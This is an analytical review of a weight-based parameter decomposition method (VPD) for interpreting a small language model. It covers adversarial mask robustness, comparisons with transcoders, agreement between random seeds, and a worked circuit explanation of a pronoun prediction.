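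The causal importance function is a network large enough that it could, in principle, recompute everything the target model does. Its size alone doesn't make the importances wrong, because unpredictable masks are still meant to stop it from taking over the computation, as in SPD. But this safeguard now depends much more on how well the decomposition withstands those masks. The developers call the function's architecture relatively simple for its task and expect better designs to predict the importances more accurately.

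The causal importance function also attends to tokens in both directions, whereas a token's activations in the target model depend only on that token and earlier ones. This makes sense because the reconstruction loss covers the outputs at every position. For example, a subcomponent that encodes the type of an opening bracket may have little effect on the next word but a large effect ten tokens later, when the model has to close the bracket.

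As a result, a subcomponent's importance at one position depends on what the model needed to predict later tokens as well as the next one. The same subcomponent can have an importance of 1 on a token in one text and 0 on the same token in another, even though the texts and the target model's activations are identical up to that point. Importances computed while a model is still generating text are therefore likely to change as more tokens arrive. Explaining a single prediction requires an importance that refers to that prediction alone, which this function was not trained to give.

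### What the decomposition kept

The 24 matrices received 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. On an average token, 205 had an importance above 0, or about 2 per cent of those alive.

| Layer | Subcomponents | Alive | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
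| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |

That averages between eight and nine active subcomponents per matrix, where each matrix has a rank of up to 768. The second layer is surprisingly sparse. Its query matrix has only 15 living subcomponents, which together span at most 15 independent directions. Anything else in that matrix lies in the delta component or in subcomponents that VPD treats as unnecessary on practically all text.

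To test the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different masks and measured its validation loss. This is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. They also report the pretraining compute recovered, which is the percentage of its own training that the target model had completed when it had the same loss. All the masked runs leave out the delta component.

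| Masks | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, no masks | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Direct masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

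A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7 per cent for the right token, and direct masks reduce this to 5.0 per cent. The drop is only 1.7 percentage points, but the target model had already reached the same loss as the decomposition with direct masks after less than a tenth of its training, because most of the improvement in a language model's loss comes early. With direct masks, the decomposition therefore accounts for roughly what the model had learned by then, but doesn't necessarily contain the same mechanisms.

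For comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent when it replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. VPD masks all layers at once, but in a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

Stochastic masks do better than direct masks because they leave the unimportant subcomponents half on, on average, whereas direct masks remove them entirely. The unimportant subcomponents therefore matter as a group. Removing all of them while keeping the others at full strength raises the loss by about 0.22 compared with keeping everything. Each one may have too small an effect to justify the sparsity penalty, in which case an importance of 0 doesn't mean that a subcomponent has no effect.

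The adversarial term seems to help. A control run with the same settings but without that term had a higher loss, especially when r was close to 0, which makes the masks nearly the same as direct masks. This is a useful sign because neither run trained on direct masks, but it comes from only one pair of runs.

Agreement between runs was moderate. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions that differed only in random seed, and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity rose from about 0.13 before training to 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions. For whole rank-one matrices, it rose from 0.01 to 0.28. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Even if this is true, a subcomponent in one run may have no close counterpart in another.

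### Damage under a longer search

The developers call the adversarial loss one of their two most important measures, along with the number of active subcomponents. To calculate the loss, they started a new adversary on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens and ran it for different numbers of steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
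| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the masked model still writes text that makes some sense. At 160 steps and beyond, it has clearly broken down. In its online version of the paper, Goodfire notes that setting all 24 matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.2. The divergence at 320 steps is roughly 60 per cent of that, even though every subcomponent with an importance of 1 is still fully on.

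A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8, if the divergence is measured in the usual direction, from the target's distribution. At 160 steps, the masked model's divergence is well above that, because it gives extremely low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the target model.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents drastically change the output. They say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and think much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't want complete robustness.

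### How much robustness is enough

Requiring too little robustness allows false decompositions, such as the lookup table with one component per training example, and makes it impossible to combine explanations. Suppose one prompt's explanation contains subcomponents P and Q, and another's contains Q and R. A joint explanation containing all three works only if R does no harm on the first prompt and P does none on the second, and direct masking never tests either case. The developers hope to combine explanations of single prompts into accounts of narrow behaviours, and eventually of the whole model, so they need subcomponents that can be safely switched on where they aren't used.

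Requiring too much robustness rules out decompositions that seem correct. In a network with superposition, circuits that are unused on a token still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01, with random signs. With all of them on, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 in magnitude. An adversary that tunes its masks to this token can keep the 500 or so positive contributions and remove the rest, for a total of about 5. The test would then mark hundreds of these circuits as important, even though the network doesn't rely on any of them on this token.

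However, the same arithmetic also exposes real mistakes, such as the many small cancelling pairs that random masks miss. A learned cancellation and an accidental one break in the same way on a single token, so the adversary can't distinguish them.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish accidental interference from learned cancellation by checking whether the same masks do damage on many inputs. The signs of accidental interference change from token to token, so a fixed choice of 500 circuits that adds 5 on one token will typically add only about 0.2, in either direction, on another. A fixed mask that breaks a learned cancellation, such as +3 against −3, breaks it on every token where it occurs. Practical uses also resemble fixed masks. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one set of subcomponents and use the edited model on all kinds of text.

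As a compromise, they therefore make the adversary share its values of r across inputs. Ideally, each subcomponent would have a single value of r for the whole dataset, but this would take too much computation. For evaluation, they use one value per subcomponent for a whole batch. The masks can still differ between tokens, because a subcomponent's mask stays at 1 wherever its importance is 1.

During training, each of the 32,768 positions in a batch has its own r for every subcomponent, which makes about 1.3 billion values in all. The method carries these values over from one batch to the next, so each is applied to a new text at every training step. The adversary updates each value three times per step with a learning rate of 0.01. Since its optimiser typically moves a value by about the learning rate per update, an r would need about 30 steps to go from 0 to 1. By then it has been applied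 to 30 different texts, so it can't adapt closely to any of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this scheme because it takes little compute, and they admit that it is not principled. Training might leave the adversary unable to find bad masks, which would make the loss misleadingly low. Evaluation with a new adversary is meant to catch this. The final adversarial loss was 0.57 in training and 0.93 in evaluation, although part of the difference may arise because training masks only some of the matrices.

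The figures for longer searches are harder to dismiss because the masks are shared. The developers describe interference as something that matters only when particular parts are removed on particular inputs. But the adversary that reached 40.2 had to use the same values of r for about 65,000 tokens, a restriction designed to stop it from tuning masks to particular inputs. By the developers' own criterion, damage across so many tokens at once points to systematic flaws in the decomposition. This conclusion is only probable, because an average could hide large differences between tokens and the developers have not published what the damaging masks have in common.

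The paper gives no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggests basing it on the ablations people will actually make. A set of masks that takes 320 optimisation steps to find is unlikely to come up by accident, and a decomposition that fails only on such masks could still be useful for editing. This is a reasonable standard for someone with a particular edit in mind, who can test it directly. It is weaker support for the claim that the 205 active subcomponents are the ones the model used, because that claim covers removing any combination of the others, including combinations nobody plans to remove.

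They also suggest improving the search by having the adversary concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other tokens in the batch, which would directly test whether explanations can be combined. They propose replacing the nearly binary importances with a scale that shows at what level of detail each subcomponent starts to matter. A researcher could then choose between a short, rough explanation and a longer, more accurate one, and the threshold for importance would no longer be fixed in training.

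### Objections and outside use

The method depends on parts of the model being unused on most tokens. A reader of the announcement worried that the circuits most worth understanding might be useful on a large share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts in constant use, citing one query and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to the previous token and are needed on almost every token. They conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. The frequency penalty can't help there, because splitting a subcomponent into two that are always important together doesn't make either one rarer.

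The developers trained the target model, designed the method, chose the measures and reported the results. The code, the trained decomposition and the training logs are public, but no independent team appears to have repeated the adversarial tests or trained a new decomposition of a language model to check the results. For a new model, the importance coefficient and the learning rates of both optimisers usually need the most tuning, and the decomposition collapses if the importance coefficient is too high.

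VPD's developers group subcomponents into larger components if they tend to be important on the same tokens. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares this with grouping them by similar effects on the output. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by shared importance scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while the main alternative scored −0.01. On the released decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, groups based on shared importance also preserved the model's predictions better than groups based on two other measures of effect.

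This suggests that the importances contain information about which subcomponents work together. It doesn't show that the importances are correct, because every grouping started from the same decomposition and Mayner did not test whether the subcomponents marked as unimportant could be removed in any combination. Goodfire hosts the study, so it may not be fully independent.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a case study from a hackathon, used the released subcomponents to choose which part of the model to train further. Performance improved immediately when the author switched from training a wider selection to training just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The author calls this something of a sanity check, and it is evidence that at least one label identified a useful part of the model. It is not evidence about the other 204 subcomponents active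 on a typical token, or about the masks that the adversary found.

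## Weight masks and transcoders compared on the same model

With direct masks, VPD's decomposition predicts text about as well as the target model did after 9.4 per cent of its training. To see how transcoders of similar sparsity would do, Bushnaq and colleagues trained some on the same 67-million-parameter model. Per-layer transcoders each imitated a single MLP layer, while cross-layer transcoders also wrote to later layers. All used the BatchTopK gate, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active latents and dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents. The team then replaced all four MLP layers at once with each method's sparse version and measured the increase in next-token loss.

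### Three ways to count active parts

A transcoder latent is active if its layer's input puts it above the gate's threshold, whereas a VPD subcomponent is active if its causal importance, a prediction of how much the whole model's output depends on it, is above a cut-off. A subcomponent can respond strongly to its input and still have an importance near 0 because later layers suppress its effect. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the response separately, as the dot product of the input with the read direction, times the length of the write direction. They expect superposition to make many more subcomponents respond than the output needs, so VPD would look much less sparse if responses were counted instead of importances.

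The parts also differ in size. In this model, a per-layer latent has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 in total. A cross-layer latent in the first layer has one read vector and four write vectors, or 3,840 numbers. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix also has 3,840 numbers, because it connects the 768 entries of the residual stream to 3,072 neurons. Each MLP layer has two such matrices.

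Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts in three ways to avoid favouring one method. The table applies all three counts to a hypothetical token on which each transcoder has 16 active latents per layer and VPD has ten active subcomponents per matrix.

| What is counted | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parts per module (an encoder or a weight matrix) | 16 | 16 | 10 |
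| Active parts that rebuild one MLP layer's output | 16 | 40 on average | 20 |
| Parameters in all active parts | 98,304 | 172,032 | 307,200 |

Under all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity. The choice of count could easily have changed this result, since VPD is the sparsest method in the top row and the least sparse in the bottom one. Its lead in active parameters is the most impressive, because VPD's parts are larger and so add more to that count.

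None of the counts includes the very large causal importance function that chooses VPD's active parts. This function also has much more information for picking a small set than a transcoder latent, which receives only its own layer's input at the current token. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that VPD trains on the model's final output, while these transcoders trained on the output of each MLP layer and so used latents on details that later layers don't use.

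### Transcoders trained on the final output

To remove that difference, the team trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the target model's predictions, as VPD does. When several layers are replaced at once, each encoder can read either the modified residual stream, which contains the errors of earlier transcoders, or a clean stream recorded from the target model. Alternatively, only one MLP layer can be replaced at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders under each set-up and evaluated every transcoder under all of them. A transcoder that reproduced its layer exactly would score the same under all of them.

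The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD. A dash marks a combination that the team plotted but gave no number for.

| Training | All four layers replaced, errors passed on | All four layers replaced, clean inputs | One layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 | – |
| Clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best | – |
| One layer at a time | 0.56 to 0.99 | – | 0.13 to 0.19 |
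| VPD, keeping importances above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms transcoders over the whole range. With clean inputs, a transcoder trained for that set-up and using 16 latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. With one layer replaced, VPD raised the loss about twice as much as the transcoders trained for that case.

But the transcoders performed very badly outside their own set-up. A rise of 0.42 in the loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, and a rise of 3.5 lowers it to 0.2 per cent. Cross-layer transcoders had the same weakness. The transcoders trained one layer at a time were the most robust, although their errors still accumulated when all four were used together.

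For example, suppose the first layer should write 10, its transcoder writes only 8, and the second layer should pass the value on unchanged. If the second transcoder trains on the faulty input, it can learn to multiply by 1.25 and output the correct 10. Given the clean value of 10, it then outputs 12.5. It has learned to imitate its own layer and also to correct the first transcoder's error, which the target model doesn't do. Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with earlier sparse autoencoders trained only on the final output, which route the computation differently from the model and vary with the random seed.

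Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD's weaker scores in the matched set-ups are to be expected from a faithful method, because VPD can't learn corrections of this kind. This is plausible, but VPD would also score lower if its decomposition were less accurate. They attribute VPD's stability partly to the fact that a masked VPD model keeps the target model's architecture and only removes some of its weights. They also point out that VPD's training masks a different random selection of matrices at each step, so it includes situations much like all three set-ups.

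The comparison can't separate these reasons, because each transcoder was trained under only one set-up. A transcoder trained with a random subset of layers replaced at each step, as in Christensen and Smith's work on GPT-2, might be stable too.

VPD's figures here are also higher than the 0.23 rise at the same cut-off when all 24 matrices, including attention, were masked. The two evaluations must differ in some way, so their figures shouldn't be mixed.

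### Finding the intruder

An explanation with few parts is of little use if nobody can tell what each part responds to. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with intruder detection, in which a language model sees a handful of texts that activate a latent or subcomponent and one intruder that doesn't, and must identify the intruder. For example, one subcomponent in the second attention layer is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", so a text marked at another kind of word should stand out. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For VPD, the researchers measured activity by causal importance. They chose intruders with a similar density of active tokens.

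VPD scored much lower when any importance above 0 counted as active than when only importances of at least 0.1 did. With the 0.1 cut-off, VPD was competitive with transcoders trained on layer outputs and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The team justifies the cut-off because dropping these small importances barely changes the validation loss, which is a good reason to leave them out of an explanation. But the team filtered weak activations only for VPD, and these are often the hardest to interpret in transcoders too. Overall, the comparison suggests that VPD's parts and the transcoders' parts are about equally readable, at least when the transcoders are trained in the usual way.

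The judge can also miss patterns that don't depend on meaning. Two query subcomponents in the second layer tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words are. The automated labelling, which also uses a language model, missed this, and an intruder test based on reading short passages could easily miss it too.

### Spare capacity and feature splitting

Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has. A small transcoder might have one latent for the word "and", while a larger one has separate latents for "and" between names, between verbs and at the start of a sentence. The larger transcoder may then have a lower loss with fewer active latents, even though the target model has only one mechanism for all three. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* also reports cases in which splitting kept the dictionaries from finding the direction that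 mattered for the computation.

To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, or from 19,456 to 155,648. Between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive in every run. By contrast, nearly all the latents in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders were alive at both dictionary sizes, so the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD's sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed with capacity. The team reports the same pattern in every other model it has decomposed with SPD or VPD.

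The capacity test and the earlier count of 9,972 use different definitions of "alive". The earlier count included subcomponents whose average importance was above one in a million, while the capacity test included those that activated at least once per million tokens. Importance can't exceed 1, so any subcomponent in the earlier count must have an importance above 0 at least once per million tokens. The capacity test should therefore have found at least as many, unless it used a higher cut-off for activity or counted fewer matrices. The flat trend is informative either way, but 6,500 to 7,000 shouldn't be taken as the number of mechanisms in the model.

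The team also checked whether the extra latents in the larger transcoder were new features or fragments of old ones. They compared write directions in small and large decompositions and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of latents had more than one match in the larger one. The same comparison between the smallest and largest VPD runs gave 2.7 per cent.

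The transcoder figure is good evidence of splitting. The VPD figure is harder to interpret, because VPD's subcomponents often have no match at all and so can't have two. Even between runs of the same size, the best match for a write direction has an average similarity of only 0.48.

The capacity test also leaves the sparsity penalties unchanged. SPD's false split in the 50-neuron toy network appeared when the importance penalty was higher and capacity was the same. VPD has corrected the error that caused the split, but the frequency penalty still favours splitting, so a similar test at several penalty strengths would be worthwhile.

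### A lookup table and what it lacks

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to the masks. They imagine a lookup table with one component for each training input, which is an extreme case of feature splitting. For the table's weights to add up to the target model's, it needs one more component, equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the other components, with an importance of 0 on every input.

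Suppose a network doubles its input using a single weight of 2, and its training data contains only three different inputs. The true decomposition has one component with a weight of 2. The lookup-table decomposition has three components with a weight of 2, one for each input, and a filler with a weight of −4. The table gives the results for an input of 1.

| | True decomposition | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
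| Sum of the weights | 2 | 2 |
| Important components | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error, direct masks | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, stochastic masks (mean) | 0 | 2 |
| Squared error, adversarial masks | 0 | 16 |

Direct masks do not distinguish the two. The importance penalty is also the same for both, and the frequency penalty is lower for the lookup table, at 3 against 6 when each input appears once. Only the harsher masks expose the lookup table, because they can remove the filler while leaving the other two components on, which triples the output from 2 to 6.

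The same requirement is what would let researchers combine explanations. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of components that are important on inputs x₁ and x₂, and write f(x | S) for the output on x when only the components in S are on. On x₁, the extra components from S₂ are just unimportant ones that stay on, and the same holds for S₁ on x₂, so robustness to every permitted mask implies

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

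A single, slightly larger model therefore explains both inputs. The lookup table fails because combining its components for two inputs gives a weight of 4, so an input of 1 produces 4 instead of 2.

The trained decomposition doesn't fully meet this requirement, since it breaks down under a long adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is robust enough to combine explanations on a large scale. The unions they care about are also a small and unusual group of masks, because they turn on the components needed for particular other inputs and remove everything else, which a random mask almost never does. A decomposition could do well on random masks and poorly on these unions, or the reverse, so measuring the loss on the unions would be the most direct check.

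Training a transcoder the same way would show whether VPD's advantages come from working with weights or from its masks. No one appears to have published a transcoder trained with stochastic or adversarial masks. The closest work is *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder with random gates drawn from a smooth approximation of a coin toss. The randomness is meant to give dead latents gradients and let the coefficients express uncertainty, not to make every combination of inactive latents harmless.

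### Agreement between random seeds

If a method finds the model's real parts, we might expect it to find the same ones when trained with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the transcoders with five seeds and compared them in the same way as the five VPD runs.

| Method | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
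| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |

Transcoders trained on layer outputs are clearly the most consistent. Among the methods trained on the final output, VPD is slightly more consistent than the others. This pattern makes sense if the training target matters more than the kind of part. Training on a layer's output constrains many directions at once, while training on the final output leaves more freedom in how the layers produce it.

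Grouping subcomponents into larger components doesn't help VPD much, since the groups have a similarity of only 0.32 between runs. In one run, the team added a penalty for errors in the hidden activations. The error fell from 0.41 to 0.33, so VPD already reproduces the activations fairly well without the penalty. The team doesn't want a perfect match, because those activations include some interference that doesn't affect the output.

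Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. A method can also be consistent but wrong if something in its training produces the same artefact every time, so it helps to examine what the consistent transcoders agree on.

### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that much of the agreement comes from latents that copy the target model's own neurons. They studied 13 published transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The MLPs in these models are gated, so a neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the incoming vector and can be positive or negative. They therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both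 have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

Neuron features make up a minority of each dictionary, but they activate more than ten times as often as other latents. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they account for 58 per cent of all activations in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They are much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing only the seed. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, which is close to 20,480, twice the number of neurons in the layer. Making the dictionary 32 times wider added few stable latents for its size, as we would expect if the extra width went mostly into splitting.

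Two further results suggest that the other latents describe the layer less well than the neuron features do. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the real layer's, whether it was computed from all the latents or from the neuron features alone. Computed from the other latents alone, the similarity was about 0.05. In the TopK transcoders, the other latents had moved much less from their random starting directions, so their directions partly reflect the initialization.

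Transcoders also find features that aren't single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of particular pairs of adjacent words, and found a suitable transcoder latent for about three-quarters of the pairs but almost never a suitable neuron. In another case, three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things were active on the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner latents for the colour. The two researchers acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders have many recurring latents that aren't neuron features, but they didn't study these latents. Their Jacobian test covers only small changes in the input, so it can't show what happens when someone removes a latent altogether.

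Neurons are also a strong baseline for replacing a layer. Keeping only a layer's most active neurons gave poor predictions, but training one linear map to correct their combined output brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders. The transcoders still reproduced the layer's output much more accurately. Part of what they learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions, which supports the objection that training on layer outputs put them at a disadvantage in the comparison with VPD. The neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of transcoder latents, but their weaker ones were less so, much as with VPD's small importances.

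The comparison by Bushnaq and colleagues has no neuron baseline. Their target model has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so the smaller transcoders had enough latents (about 4,000) to copy most of them. Copied neurons might explain some of the 0.81 similarity between seeds. Nobody has tested that on this model, or checked how many of VPD's subcomponents each follow a single neuron. A replacement built from the model's most active neurons would be easy to add, and would show how much either method improves on the model's own neurons.

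### A layer with known parts

In an ordinary language model, there is no list of the true parts to check these methods against. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by using a model whose parts are known by design. Each of the model's five MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the layer's output on a given token, so that output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss.

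The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, so either could in principle recover the layer's neurons exactly. For every neuron, they found the latent whose write direction was closest to the neuron's. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder still scored higher with 4 or 16 active latents, or with other gates, so its lead didn't depend on copying the layer's exact design.

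This supports learning what a layer does rather than only describing its output, and VPD takes that idea further by working with the weights themselves. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has found the layer's parts. The transcoder left only 1 per cent of the layer's output unexplained, yet the typical neuron's closest latent pointed about 45 degrees away from it. Since this happened even under ideal conditions, we can't tell from the loss curves in the VPD comparison which method found the right parts.

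The same work shows why neurons may be the wrong parts to look for in a dense model. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones, and one responded to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. That neuron's write direction was close to a weighted average of the originals' directions, so the weights retain some trace of them. Training a transcoder and VPD on this compressed layer would be a harder and more realistic test, because its neurons are no longer the parts a good method should recover. The researchers know which 8,192 parts those are, so they could check the results.

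## Six components or 150: two masks for one pronoun prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues also used VPD's subcomponents to explain single predictions by the 67-million-parameter model. In one example, "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To do so, it has to predict a possessive pronoun, carry information forward from "princess" and associate princesses with female pronouns. The team fitted new masks to this one prediction to find the subcomponents responsible. Fitting direct masks left 6 subcomponents, while fitting stochastic and adversarial masks together left 150.

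### Response and importance

Explanations of this kind combine a subcomponent's causal importance with its activation, which is how strongly it responds to the input. A subcomponent can respond strongly without being important. For example, one query subcomponent in the second attention layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". It responds to "was" in "Senator Ensign was living at the C Street house" but isn't important there, whereas it is important in "it was announced that". A comparison of many such texts showed that its importance usually depends on an earlier "it", "there" or "here".

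This is because a query subcomponent has no effect without a matching key. Two key subcomponents match this query subcomponent. One responds to "it", and the other mostly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Suppose the query subcomponent has an activation of 5 on a verb and matches a key subcomponent with strength 0.4. If the key subcomponent has an activation of 3 on an earlier "it", the pair adds 5 × 0.4 × 3 = 6 to the attention score. If the key subcomponent is inactive on every earlier token, the pair adds 0, and removing the query subcomponent changes nothing.

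A part can also be important without doing something sensible. For example, the same pair can direct attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Edges between subcomponents

To trace how information reaches "her", the team draws a graph whose nodes are subcomponents at particular tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

attr(s → t) = (∂a_t / ∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s

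Here a_s and a_t are the source and target activations, and g_s is the source's causal importance. The star means the gradient calculation blocks every path through other subcomponents, so the edge measures only the source's direct effect.

For example, suppose a source with activation 2 raises the target by 0.5 per unit directly. It also raises a middle subcomponent by 3 per unit, which in turn raises the target by 1 per unit. The ordinary gradient is 3.5, so multiplying it by the source's activation would give the source a credit of 7. The middle subcomponent has an activation of 6 and would get 6, so the credits would add up to 13 although the target's activation is 7. With the other paths blocked, the source gets 1 and the middle subcomponent gets 6, which add up to 7.

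The factor g_s drops edges from subcomponents that respond strongly but could be removed without harm, so the edges into a target no longer have to add up to its activation.

A bigger limitation is that the gradient describes only small changes around the activations on this prompt. Paths into the second matrix of an MLP pass through neurons, and paths into an attention output matrix pass through attention weights. Both kinds of path are nonlinear, unlike those between transcoder latents on the same token. When attention is saturated, as in the example where APD's gradient scores were unreliable, an edge can look negligible even though removing its source would change where the head attends.

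As a first attempt to measure how complicated the interactions at the neurons are, the team estimated how often two subcomponents push hard on the same neurons at the same token, a measure they call crude. Most pairs interacted much less than a subcomponent does with itself, but a few subcomponents interacted with nearly all the others, and strong interactions were especially common in the second layer.

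Nobody could calculate the 0.586 from the graph alone, even with perfect edges, because an edge records how strongly one node influenced another on this prompt but leaves out the function that connects them.

### Fitting masks to one word

VPD's causal importance function keeps far more subcomponents than are needed to predict "her". It keeps 205 per token on average, which would come to about 600 for the three tokens up to "lost". The team therefore fitted a separate set of importances to this prediction.

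They first ran the trained function on the prompt and listed the subcomponents with an importance above 0 at each position. Each one on the list got its own trainable number, which started from the function's output and passed through the same hard sigmoid. The importances of all the others stayed at 0. The model's weights and the subcomponents stayed frozen, so the optimiser adjusted only a list of numbers, much as in the search on Gemma 9B but for one prompt instead of a task. The loss was

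−ln P(her) + λ × importance penalty

where P(her) is the probability of "her" after "lost" under the masks. In one version, training calculated P with direct masks. In the other, half the weight went to stochastic masks and half to adversarial ones. Both versions ran for 2,000 steps.

VPD usually keeps the adversary from exploiting accidental interference by making it share its choices across many texts, which isn't possible with a single prompt. The team instead let the adversary choose masks only for subcomponents on the original list and drew the rest at random. If the causal importance function wrongly gave a subcomponent an importance of 0, the new fit can't bring it back, and the adversary can't choose its mask to expose the mistake.

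It was unclear whether the adversary would still be needed, because a fit with frozen subcomponents has much less freedom to construct a false explanation than VPD's training does. To test this, the team also fitted direct masks. They mention in a footnote a third fit that used only stochastic masks. The table gives the probability of "her" when each result is tested with each kind of mask.

| Masks used for fitting | Subcomponents kept | Direct test | Stochastic test | Adversarial test |
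|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" but don't suppress other pathways that would produce different words. On the first two tests, the six look like a complete explanation, and the rest of the model seems only to interfere. But the adversary can nearly eliminate "her" without changing any of the six.

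A cancelling pair, like A and B in the earlier sum, could have this effect. Suppose the only candidates are "her" and "his". One subcomponent adds 4 to the score for "her", a second adds 6 to the score for "his", and a third subtracts 6 from the score for "his". The probability of "her" is 0.98 with the first subcomponent alone or with all three. Under stochastic masks, "his" scores higher than "her" in only one of 18 draws on average. An adversary that keeps the second subcomponent and removes the third lowers the probability of "her" to 0.12. To prevent this, the fit has to keep all three.

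The size of the graph also depends on λ, which was 1.0 for the direct fit and 0.09 for the adversarial one. This difference can't explain much of the gap between 6 and 150 subcomponents, though a penalty eleven times as strong would normally make the comparison unfair. With the six subcomponents, the prediction loss is only 0.11. The penalty is averaged over the prompt's six tokens, so at the lower λ each fully important subcomponent would add 0.015 to the total loss. Any mask that kept more than 13 of them would then have a higher total loss than the six-part mask, even if it predicted "her" perfectly. Under adversarial masks, the six give a prediction loss above 7.6, so keeping many more can be worth the added penalty.

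### Two pathways to "her"

The two strongest positive edges into "her" in the 150-part graph come from separate pathways. The first carries information about gender from the "princess" token through two subcomponents of the first MLP layer. The second of these subcomponents is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. A value subcomponent in the fourth attention layer then picks up the information, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". When the team removed that output subcomponent from the target model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". This is good evidence that the subcomponent matters, because the rest of the model was intact.

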